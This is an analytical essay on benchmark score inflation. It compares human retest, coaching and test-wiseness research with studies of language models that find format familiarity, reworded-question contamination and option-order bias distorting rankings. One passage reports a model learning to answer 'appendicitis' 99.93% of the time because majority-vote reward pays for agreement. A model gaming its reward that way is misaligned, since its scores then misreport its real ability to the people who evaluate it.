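Qwen's answers fit this account fairly well. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same question, though the model may already have been able to use it and done so only rarely.

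How well skills carry over between tasks does not seem to depend on similar subject matter. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), practice at Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, prepared models for simulated science tasks better than practice at realistic household tasks did. The paper recommends training tasks that require complex planning and give the model a lot of information to track. Specialised knowledge carries over much less. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that a model with extra training in finance got worse in every unrelated domain that depended heavily on knowledge.

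In these experiments, training on office work improved software engineering, which would not happen if every skill were separate. The same mathematics training also made one model better and another worse at the same task, which would not happen if one ability governed everything. The results look most like overlapping skills, where training helps on tasks that use the same ways of working. Most of the models were much weaker than the current leaders, so transfer could be greater or smaller in the strongest models.

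### What holds if the factor is contingent

Even if the general factor mostly reflects developers' spending, a composite still summarizes how well today's models perform across the benchmarks. It can also predict results on other tasks that developers are paying to improve, because the same budgets and priorities affect those tasks too.

It need not hold for a developer with different priorities. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of effort to spend on ten separate skills. One puts ten units into each skill and the other puts all 100 into coding. Their models have the same average, but the first is a generalist and the second can only write code. The second model could not exist in a purely deep world. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own domain.

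The choice of benchmarks makes this problem harder to notice. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, among other things. Developers have commercial reasons to do well on valuable tasks and widely used tests, so the index is likely to concentrate on skills that most of them are already investing in. A skill that few customers want could lag far behind without much effect on a model's score.

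Forecasts also depend on which world is closer to the truth. In a contingent world, Burnham expects models to keep improving at all skills only as long as growth and investment let developers pay for each improvement. If the money ran short, developers would have to choose which skills to improve, and benchmark scores that had risen together for years could start to diverge.

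## How human test scores rise without a rise in ability

A general factor, whatever its cause, is calculated from test scores, and people can raise their scores without becoming more able. Applicants for jobs and university places retake ability tests, pay for coaching and learn how examiners write questions. Psychologists have measured how much each of these raises scores, but have found it harder to tell whether ability rises too.

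### Taking a test again

Researchers usually report a gain as an effect size, d, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the scores. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so a d of 0.2 corresponds to 3 points.

As many as 25% to 50% of applicants to employers and colleges take cognitive ability tests more than once. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled studies of people who retook such tests. The average gain across 75 samples was d = 0.24, or 3.6 IQ points, according to a summary by Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018). People gained more if they got identical questions the second time or had coaching in between. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), a larger meta-analysis of 786 test outcomes from 122 studies, found effects of similar size.

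People may score higher on repeated questions because they remember the answers, but memory of specific answers can't explain a gain on new questions of the same kind. That gain must come from something less specific, such as understanding the instructions, feeling calmer or having found a method that works. It could also come from greater ability, but an hour or two of testing is unlikely to make anyone much more intelligent.

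Scores can keep rising after the second attempt. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, followed 4,726 candidates for police jobs who retook identical tests. Their scores rose on the second attempt and again on the third.

In *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005), Lievens, Buyse and Sackett found a larger gain among applicants to medical studies in Belgium. Those who retook the cognitive ability test gained half a standard deviation on average, or 7.5 IQ points. Part of a gain like this can be luck, because people who retake an admission exam have mostly failed it, and some of them failed because they had a bad day. If a test has a reliability of 0.8 and the retakers first scored half a standard deviation below average, their average would rise by 0.1 standard deviations even if practice had no effect.

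### Coaching for admission tests

Coaching is harder to study than retesting because students choose whether to pay for it. Those who do may be more ambitious, have richer parents, or be studying harder in other ways. As Derek Briggs points out in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, a comparison of average gains that ignores these differences will be biased.

The best-known attempt to deal with this is a study of the SAT, the American college admission test. Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, used a nationally representative survey of more than 4,000 students who took the test in 1995–96, about 500 of whom had attended coaching programmes outside school. They estimated the effect of coaching with several statistical methods that adjust for differences between coached and uncoached students. In the version published in 1999, they estimated that coaching raised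 mathematics scores by 13 to 18 points. SAT sections are scored from 200 to 800 with a standard deviation of about 100, so the effect is a d of 0.13 to 0.18.

Coaching companies had claimed average improvements of more than 100 points. The two kinds of figure can both be honest because, as Briggs told Education Week (2001), "a gain is different from an effect". Suppose coached students gain 40 points between their first and second attempts, and similar students without coaching gain 22 by maturing, learning more at school and knowing what to expect. Coaching then caused only 18 of the 40 points.

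Critics of the SAT dispute the low estimates. FairTest, a group that campaigns against heavy reliance on such tests, describes in *Redux* a course run by Jack Kaplan, a mathematics professor. His 34 previously uncoached students had 20 hours of classes and 7 to 12 hours of individual tutoring, and their mathematics scores rose by 78 points on average. That figure includes whatever they would have gained without the course. Still, Kaplan's course was intensive, while the national survey averaged over courses of every kind, so his may well have had a larger effect than 18 points. According to *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT*, an earlier investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission found that coaching added almost nothing to students' scores at one school and 20 to 30 points at another, though self-selection could account for some of that gain.

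| Preparation | Evidence | Size (d) | On an IQ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt at an ability test | 75 samples | 0.24 | 3.6 points |
| Second attempt at a medical admission test | People who retook it | 0.5 | 7.5 points |
| SAT mathematics coaching, national survey | Adjusted comparison | 0.13–0.18 | 2–3 points |
| SAT mathematics coaching, the better of two schools | Adjusted, but self-selection remains | 0.2–0.3 | 3–4.5 points |
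| Kaplan's SAT course | 34 students, before and after | 0.78 | 12 points |

The last column only converts the units, since nobody gave these students an IQ test. Some of the coaching effect may be real learning. A student who revises algebra for the SAT knows more algebra afterwards, and the SAT is supposed to measure that. The criticism that a test rewards preparation instead of ability is stronger when the preparation is unrelated to the subject.

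### Marks from the format alone

Test-wiseness is the purest example of a skill that raises scores without raising ability. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* quotes Millman, Bishop and Ebel's 1965 definition of it as the capacity to use "the characteristics and formats of the test" or of the test situation to get a high score. They considered it independent of subject knowledge. It includes budgeting time, guessing when there is no penalty and spotting clues that the examiner left by accident.

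One such clue is convergence. Suppose a question about a drug offers "20 mg by mouth", "20 mg by injection" and "50 mg by mouth". The first option shares its dose with the second and its route with the third. An examiner who writes each wrong answer by changing one detail of the right answer will produce this pattern, so the first option is the best guess even for someone who has never heard of the drug.

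*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two versions of a test of this skill, each with 24 questions, four for each of six clues. Besides convergence, the clues included a correct option that is longer than the others, a word that appears in both the question and the right answer, and a question that gives away the answer to another. The 39 entering medical students who took the test averaged 64% on one version and 66% on the other. Guessing would average 25% on questions with four options. These students were presumably experienced at exams, so their scores are weak evidence about people in general.

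The clues also appear in professionally written tests. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, Yang gave 390 Chinese candidates a test of test-wiseness and a practice version of the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. Yang judged that about half to two thirds of the listening and reading questions were susceptible to test-wise methods. But in a smaller group who explained their reasoning aloud, the test-wise candidates also knew more and used that knowledge to interpret the clues. Although test-wiseness is defined as independent of knowledge, people who have one often have the other, so a correlation between test-wiseness and exam results overstates how many marks candidates gain by exploiting the format.

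The usual correction for guessing does not remove the marks a candidate gains by ruling out wrong options. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a candidate who knows 60 answers and guesses blindly on the other 40 would score 70% on average. Counting 25% as zero, as Epoch AI does for multiple-choice benchmarks, brings the score back to 60%. A test-wise candidate with the same knowledge might rule out two options on half of the unknown questions. That candidate would gain an average of 15 marks from guessing instead of 10, for a corrected score of 67%.

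### Learning a strategy for Raven's matrices

Preparation can raise scores even on Raven's matrices, a test with no words and no school content. Each problem shows a grid of patterns with one piece missing, and the test-taker must work out the rules and choose the missing piece from several options. Psychologists have long treated the test as one of the best measures of fluid reasoning, also called fluid intelligence.

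People approach these problems in two main ways. In constructive matching, they work out from the grid what the missing piece must look like, then find it among the options. In response elimination, they go back and forth between the grid and the options, ruling options out one by one. *Eye Movements and Cognitive Strategy in a Fluid Intelligence Test* found that better performers switched back and forth less. It suggests that people may use elimination to cope with limited working memory, since they can look back at the patterns instead of remembering them.

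Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg (2015), in *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?*, tested whether changes in strategy explain score gains. They recorded the eye movements of 35 people who took the advanced version of Raven's twice. They used the order in which each person looked at the parts of a problem to estimate how systematic that person's approach was and how it had changed. These changes accounted for a third of the variance in score gains. When the researchers controlled for these changes in strategy, the remaining gain was no longer statistically significant.

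This is good evidence that some of the gain came from strategy, but weaker evidence that all of it did. With 35 people, an average gain must be at least about a third of the standard deviation of the individual gains to reach significance, so the study could have missed a modest real improvement. Two thirds of the variance in gains also remained unexplained, though much of that could be ordinary day-to-day fluctuation.

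It is reasonable to treat finding a good strategy as a sign of intelligence the first time someone takes a test. But people taking it a second time may simply reuse a strategy they already found or were taught, and they then get credit for finding a strategy without having to find one.

### Whether gains are largest on the tests most tied to g

Researchers need results from several tests to determine whether a gain is a gain in g. A rise in g should raise each test's score in proportion to its g loading, so a test with a loading of 0.8 should gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4. The first method, called the method of correlated vectors, therefore correlates the tests' loadings with their gains.

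*Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), by Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues, analysed 64 test–retest studies with 26,990 participants. After corrections for statistical artefacts such as unreliable measurement, the correlation between a test's g loading and its score gain was −1.00. The gains were smallest on the tests with the highest loadings, the opposite of what a rise in g would produce. In a separate study in South Africa, people took Raven's matrices before and after training in solving such problems. Those with low initial scores gained more, and after the training the individual questions were less closely tied to g.

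The method has serious weaknesses. One is that a negative correlation doesn't rule out a rise in g. Suppose g rises by 0.3 standard deviations, and practice also adds something specific to each test:

| Loading | Gain from g | Specific gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The loadings and total gains correlate at −0.98, even though most of the gain across these four tests comes from g. The −1.00 therefore shows that retest gains do not follow the pattern of g loadings, but it cannot show that g stayed the same. Corrections can also change a correlation substantially, so a corrected value of −1.00 is better evidence that the true relationship is strong than that it is perfect.

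Another difficulty is that the number of data points is the number of tests, not the number of people, and a typical battery has about ten. With ten tests, a correlation of −0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 0.3, however many people took them. Pooling many studies helps, but less than it seems to if the studies use the same few batteries. Differences in reliability also push the correlation upwards, because an unreliable test tends to have both a low loading and a small standardised gain, and researchers have to correct for this. The data also do not all agree, since earlier results on practice had not shown that tests with higher loadings are less susceptible to preparation.

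### Measurement invariance

A better method is to test the whole measurement model at once. A set of tests has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same expected scores, whichever group they belong to and whenever they take the tests. In the usual factor model, each test has a straight-line relationship with ability:

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

The intercept is the expected score of someone with an ability of zero, which by convention is the average of the first group. Measurement invariance requires both numbers to be the same in the two groups. If the intercept differs, everyone in one group gets a bonus of the same size, and psychologists speak of uniform bias. If the loading differs, the size of the bonus depends on ability. (Strict invariance also requires the same amount of random error.)

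Suppose an unprepared group averages 50 on each of three tests. A second group is half a standard deviation more able and has also had coaching on matrix puzzles, which adds six points. The loadings are in points per standard deviation of ability.

| Test | Loading | Unprepared group | Second group, from ability alone | Second group, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
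| Arithmetic | 8 | 50 | 54 | 54 |
| Matrices | 6 | 50 | 53 | 59 |
| Average | 8 | 50 | 54 | 56 |

The second group scores six points higher on the composite, but only four of those points come from ability. A researcher who had only the composite averages would estimate the difference in ability at 6/8, or 0.75 standard deviations, instead of 0.5. The researcher could detect the error from the separate tests, because dividing each test's difference by its loading gives 0.5 for vocabulary, 0.5 for arithmetic and 1.5 for matrices, and no single difference in ability can produce all three.

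Correlations within each group would not reveal it, because a bonus of six points for everyone changes no one's rank, so the loadings stay the same. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, warn against the widespread belief that equal loadings are enough to establish measurement invariance. They reanalysed data on ethnic minority children who took a Dutch IQ test and found that bias was quite severe, though it looked small when researchers ignored the intercepts.

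The method can't always separate ability from other influences on scores. The table's numbers would fit equally well if the second group were 1.5 standard deviations more able but had a handicap of ten points in vocabulary and eight in arithmetic. Researchers normally prefer the explanation with fewer biased tests, which is sensible if most tests are sound but misleading otherwise. And if coaching had added five points to vocabulary, four to arithmetic and three to matrices, the result would look exactly like a gain of half a standard deviation in real ability. Failing the test of invariance therefore shows that a gain isn't entirely in the common factor, but passing doesn't prove that it is, because something else could have affected all the tests in the same proportions.

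Estrada and colleagues (2015) applied this kind of analysis to practice. They gave 477 university students the same four intelligence tests twice, four weeks apart. In between, some students did 18 sessions of memory training, others did 18 of speed training, and the rest did no training. All three groups improved markedly, but a rise in the factor common to the four tests did not account for the changes. This agrees with te Nijenhuis and colleagues' result but does not depend on correlating a handful of loadings with gains.

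Researchers still know little about which steps in solving a problem improve when people retake a test. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) observe that earlier researchers mostly examined general scores, often just subtracting the first from the second. They propose studying retest effects separately for each mental operation a task requires.

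### The long-run rise in IQ scores

In the largest known rise in test scores, average IQ scores in many countries went up by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Over six decades it adds up to 18 points, so an average person from the start of that period would have an IQ of 82 by the norms at the end of it. Few people believe their grandparents were that much less intelligent. Better nutrition, longer schooling and smaller families might have raised ability somewhat, but people may also have become more used to tests and the abstract puzzles in them.

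Beaujean (2014) argues that comparing average scores over time gives only first-glance evidence, because it assumes the test measures the same thing in the same way in each generation. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested this assumption on five datasets. Three were Dutch: adults who took the Wechsler test in 1967 and 1999, young people who took an aptitude test in 1984 and 1995, and children who took an IQ test in 1982 and 1993. The other two came from earlier studies in Estonia and Denmark. Each comparison used different people from two generations, so nobody was remembering the questions from an earlier test.

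Measurement invariance failed in these comparisons. Some subtests, but not others, had uniform bias, meaning that equally able people from the two generations could expect different scores on them. The researchers therefore could not attribute the whole rise to the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure. This leaves open how much of the rise was real, since ability can rise while the way the tests work also changes, as in the example with the matrix puzzles.

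Other evidence points the same way but is less conclusive. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013), in *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, pooled 11 comparisons with 16,663 people and found a correlation of −0.38 between *g* loadings and long-run gains. This correlation is much weaker than the one for retesting and is open to the same objections. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) propose that retesting gains and long-run gains are alike. In their account, people get better at rule-based problems by learning the rules without noticing, and Raven's matrices are especially sensitive to both kinds of gain.

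At least one rise in scores passes the check. Researchers gave a version of Raven's to representative German-speaking samples, 1,223 people in all, in 2001, 2011, 2018 and 2024. Measurement invariance held across the four dates. Scores did not change for the first ten years and then rose. A single test can't show whether g rose, but the result suggests that the biases in twentieth-century gains need not apply to later ones.

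### How inflated scores affect rankings and predictions

Score gains change how people rank only when some people gain more than others. The effect is largest near the top, where even a small average gain can change who comes first. Suppose an employer sets a cutoff that 10% of unpractised applicants reach. If other applicants of the same ability have taken the test before and gained 0.24 standard deviations, 15% of them will pass. At a cutoff that only 1% of unpractised applicants reach, practised applicants are nearly twice as likely to pass.

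Inflated scores can still predict outcomes such as job performance. A uniform gain doesn't change correlations, and uneven gains reduce them less than one might expect. If the gains are unrelated to ability or to the outcome and have a standard deviation of s, measured in standard deviations of the original scores, the correlation between score and outcome is multiplied by 1/√(1 + s²). The lower estimate of the correlation between ability tests and job performance is 0.31. Gains with a standard deviation of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.28, and gains with a standard deviation of 1 would reduce it to 0.22.

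The meaning of a particular score changes more. Among the Belgian medical students, those who passed on the first attempt did better in their studies than those who reached the same score on the second. An admissions office that treated the two scores as equal would have expected too much of the second group. For the knowledge test, though, second scores predicted performance better than first scores, perhaps because some applicants used the time between attempts to learn the material.

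Retaking a test can even be a good sign. Among 1,515 of the police candidates who were eventually hired, those who had needed more attempts did better in training and were less likely to leave. Hausknecht and his co-authors had expected this, reasoning that people who keep trying are persistent and want the job. The score was no longer a pure measure of ability, and the number of attempts gave further information about the candidate.

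Preparation can also change what a test measures. *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests* (Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad, 2007) studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes ability test. Scores on the second attempt were less closely tied to g and more closely tied to memory, and they no longer predicted the outcome that first scores had predicted. The shift toward memory makes sense because people who have seen a puzzle before can recall the answer instead of working it out. The study covers only one test, and retakers are an unusual group, so a complete loss of prediction is probably not typical.

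The same test can thus measure g well in unprepared people and poorly in coached people, and a study that mixes the two groups may miss the difference. If scores correlate with later performance at 0.5 among the unprepared and at zero among the coached, and the two groups are equal in size, average and spread, the correlation in the whole sample is 0.25. The test then looks mediocre for everyone, even though it predicts performance well for the unprepared half and not at all for the coached half.

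## Format familiarity and test-taking strategy in language models

Language models also differ in how prepared they are for tests, even when no developer has cheated. One model may have seen thousands of multiple-choice questions in training, and another hardly any. Researchers who test animals have the same problem and, as *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) points out, must consider an animal's earlier training and its familiarity with the experimental setup before they interpret a result. Premise 4, that the score still tracks capability when developers prepare for the tests, depends on how much such differences distort scores.

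### Why newer models did better

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the tests when training a model. Some developers add questions and answers to the text a model first learns from. Others try several mixtures of training text and keep the one that leads to the best benchmark scores. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

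They compared 56 open models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the exam questions of MMLU and the word problems of GSM8K. All were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Developers' reports began to mention training on the test task in late 2023, so the researchers split the models at November 2023 and fitted this equation:

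score = guessing rate + a × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + lead × newer

Here "newer" is 1 for models trained after the cutoff and 0 for the rest, so the lead is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same training compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some that had scored at chance level gained more than ten points.

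This result alone does not show that the newer models were merely more familiar with the tests, because 600,000 problems can teach a model mathematics as well as the format. A second experiment is cleaner, because it put the same questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, a model sees all four options and picks one. In the cloze format, it sees only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation. The table shows the size of the gap between newer and older models in percentage points:

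| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science, unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The questions require the same knowledge in both formats, so most of the newer models' lead came from skill at multiple choice. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, since a model that had memorised them should also have done better on the cloze version. Psychologists would call this a failure of measurement invariance, because older and newer models that do equally well on one version have different expected scores on the other.

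A cloze test also gives a model no list of options to compare, so the model cannot answer by ruling out wrong options, as some people do on Raven's matrices.

Familiarity also distorted rankings. At equal compute, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models scored no better than guessing. After the extra training, all three families followed much the same trend. The apparent progress per unit of compute since November 2023 shrank about sixfold. However, this comparison covers only models that predate reasoning models, and developers have used far more compute since then, so the result does not mean that most of the rise in composite scores is an illusion.

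Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not want to ban the practice. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. For each model and benchmark, the procedure was as follows:

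1. Train the model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training questions, which are separate from its test questions. The model goes through them five times, and the researchers repeat this at three learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model).
2. Check the resulting versions on a further set of questions and keep the best one.
3. Give that version the test.

The researchers ranked 1,464 specially trained models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

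| | Without equal training | With equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions without options) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance in the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variance in the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. At 0.76 the share is 12%, so equal training halved the disagreement. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Without equal training, even the two mathematics tests often ranked a pair of models in opposite orders.

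Unequal familiarity therefore distorted the scores, yet removing it made the general factor stronger. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose a score is the sum of ability, with a variance of 1, and familiarity with that particular benchmark, with a variance of 0.45. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 1/1.45, or 0.69, and the first component of 24 such benchmarks accounts for 70% of the variance. If equal training cuts the variance of familiarity to 0.17, the correlation rises to 0.85 and the first component's share to 86%. Zhang and colleagues found the same two shares.

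Familiarity could also have raised the correlation between benchmarks. If some developers had prepared their models for every benchmark and others for none, preparation would have been a common factor. Adding a shared variance of 0.45 to the second case raises the correlation to 1.45/1.62, or 0.90, and the first component's share to 90%. Equal training would then have lowered the share to 86% instead of raising it. The results suggest that preparation among these models differed mainly from benchmark to benchmark, and that it hid part of the general factor instead of creating it.

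### Reasons for caution about the stronger factor

Zhang and colleagues say their method measures a model's potential, which differs from what it can do now. A model that does well only after training on 50,000 medical questions is of little use to someone who needs medical answers today.

Besides teaching the format, the training gives every model much of the same knowledge, so it removes real differences as well as unfair advantages. If one developer had focused on medicine and another on mathematics, equal training in both subjects would make their models more alike. The result is therefore good evidence that models respond to training along nearly one dimension, but weaker evidence that finished products differ along only one.

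The stronger factor may also be due in large part to model size. Models' scores on it rise with the compute used to train them, and the sample runs from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Larger models may learn more from the same training. The finding supports premise 2, that one dimension captures most of the differences, but gives little support to premise 3, that this dimension is a capability and not a by-product of size.

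Guessing could also explain some of the increase. Scores near chance correlate only weakly, so raising models' scores above chance would strengthen correlations even if familiarity had varied little across benchmarks.

Evidence from outside the benchmarks makes it less likely that the training created the agreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how well models predicted text from Wikipedia, the arXiv archive of research papers and the question site StackExchange. All the text dated from 2025, after the models' release, so no model could have learned from it. Base models' rankings on this measure, before any extra training, agreed with their benchmark rankings after that training, with an average τ of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51, probably because that training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text. Huang and colleagues had earlier found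 a similar link between prediction and benchmark scores.

The biggest open question is whether equal training would have the same effect on the models at the top of the ECI. All the models tested were small by current standards, and nearly all of the 24 benchmarks were multiple-choice or similar. Repeating the test on leading models would be hard because some companies do not easily let outsiders train their models, and many newer benchmarks come without training questions.

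In Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad's study of people, by contrast, scores on a second attempt were less closely tied to g. Training on Raven's matrices similarly weakened the link between its questions and g. One possible reason for the difference is that these people had learned to solve the problems the test used to measure their reasoning, whereas many of the models were still learning how to answer at all. The range of test-takers also matters, since job candidates differ far less from one another than a 70-million-parameter model does from a 14-billion-parameter one.

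### Practice without an answer key

Train-before-test results depend on the choice of training questions. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained copies of one small model, each on 1,000 examples from a different collection of worked solutions. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

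Their alternative needs almost no training data. The model is first trained on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what form an answer should take. It then generates 32 answers to each of the benchmark's own questions, without the answer key, and reinforcement learning rewards the most common answer.

The method made model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely. Models write out a number on GSM8K and choose an option on MathQA. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.58 before practice to 0.91 after it.

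Wang and Heckel also used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on mathematics, with versions that various researchers had trained further to reason. In published results, these versions scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. Once every model had practised in this way, the gap almost disappeared.

Practice of this kind can only make a model give its most common answer more often. It provides no information about which answers are right, so the base model must already have been able to solve many of the problems. This agrees with the idea that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Hayes and colleagues found something similar in people, whose gains on Raven's matrices came at least partly from changes in strategy.

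The practice did more than help models memorise the test. In a separate check, models practised on half of MATH500 and then did almost equally well on both halves.

There are two reasons to treat the vanishing gap with some caution. The 27-point gap comes from other researchers' results, while Wang and Heckel ran the later tests themselves, so differences in setup may explain part of the change. They also limited answers to 3,072 tokens (pieces of words), which could hold back models trained to reason at length. Even so, models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which learned from a stronger model's reasoning, kept a consistent lead, so some training evidently adds abilities that practice with the format does not.

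Unfamiliar tasks can also make models look much worse than they are. On a test of diagnosis from patients' records, Google's small Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after practice. The first score suggests trouble with the task itself, since even a model with no medical knowledge should be able to guess. Two Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors after practice, though this comparison slightly favours the models because the doctors had not practised on the test.

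When the method was used without the initial worked question, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement. Majority voting is also unsuitable for computer code, because correct programs can differ widely.

### Learning from reworded questions

Training data can closely resemble a test without including any of its questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. For example, if a test question asks for a program that flattens a nested list, a training example might contain another program that does the same thing.

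The developers of the model Olmo 3 publish its training data. A search of that data found at least one equivalent for every question in MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard filters compare wording, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

The 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain than it looks, because a language model judged at least 100 candidates per problem and, in a manual check, wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would almost always include at least one false match. The researchers used a second model to remove such errors, so the figure depends on how well that model worked. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the closest matches were real equivalents, far more than the first model's errors could produce.

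Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over.

| Benchmark and training | Unseen questions | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), no extra training | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, reworded questions | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
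| MuSR, exact questions | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), no extra training | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded questions | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| ZebraLogic, exact questions | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| MBPP, no extra training | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, reworded questions | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP, exact questions | 48.8% | 49.2% |

The model gained about 20 points on MuSR even though it had never seen those questions or reworded versions of them. Texts on similar subjects that did not pose the same problems had almost no effect. The researchers use the term "shallow generalization" for such a gain, which extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

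A test-wise candidate who has learned how a particular examiner writes wrong answers would show the same pattern. People usually gain more on repeated questions than on new ones, but Olmo 3 improved equally on both halves of MuSR, so remembered answers cannot explain most of its gain.

The evidence that the gain did not extend beyond MuSR is weaker. TrueDetective, the related benchmark of detective puzzles, was so hard that Olmo 3 scored only slightly above the 24% expected from guessing. A moderate improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. The extra training also included step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may have learned a way of reasoning as well as the pattern of the puzzles.

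The other two benchmarks do not follow the same pattern. Reworded logic puzzles did not help, and one version made results clearly worse. Reworded programming problems raised scores on HumanEval, a related test, by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP itself. So wider skills can improve along with the score, and researchers have to check the effect of reworded questions for each benchmark.

A further experiment with MuSR used a more realistic amount of preparation, based on the researchers' estimate that about four in every 10,000 training examples were equivalents of any given MBPP question. They trained three base models on 10,000 examples, including four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions. On the other 125 questions, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained without MuSR material. For Olmo 3, the gap was partly due to the version without MuSR material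 getting worse during training, but the two Qwen models showed effects of similar size.

This creates a problem for premise 4. One way to check for inflated scores is to write new questions in the style of an old benchmark and see whether models do worse on them. Models that have learned the style will do well on the new questions too, so this check can miss the inflation. Keeping a benchmark's questions private guards against leaks, but not against familiarity with the style if similar questions are public.

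Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the more basic objection that developers may simply train models on every common kind of task. Users might not care that a model generalizes only shallowly if it has been trained on whatever they need. That is a fair defence of a model as a product, but it means a composite score may predict performance well on familiar kinds of work and less well on unfamiliar ones.

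### Clues in the options, their order and the wording

Models can use the same shortcuts on multiple-choice questions as test-wise students. The most direct way to detect this is to remove the question and show only the options. Any score above chance must then come from clues in the options or from having seen the question before. Comparing cloze and multiple-choice formats cannot separate the use of such clues from the simpler skill of picking one option from a list.

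Neither equal training nor the usual correction for guessing would necessarily remove the problem. Equal training could teach every model to use the same clues, and the correction leaves in any marks gained by ruling out wrong options.

The order of the options can also affect scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that smaller models are especially prone to choosing option A. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and picks A for the other 60. If the right answers to those 60 are spread evenly over four options, it scores 55%, the same as it would average by guessing at random on them. If A is right for 40% of them, it scores 64% without knowing any more answers.

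Testers can solve this by asking each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and giving credit only if the model is right every time. The model in the example would then score 40%. Wang and Heckel also rotated options, but to keep models from learning to always choose the same letter. A student who always guesses A gains or loses in the same way, but examiners can rarely ask one person the same question four times.

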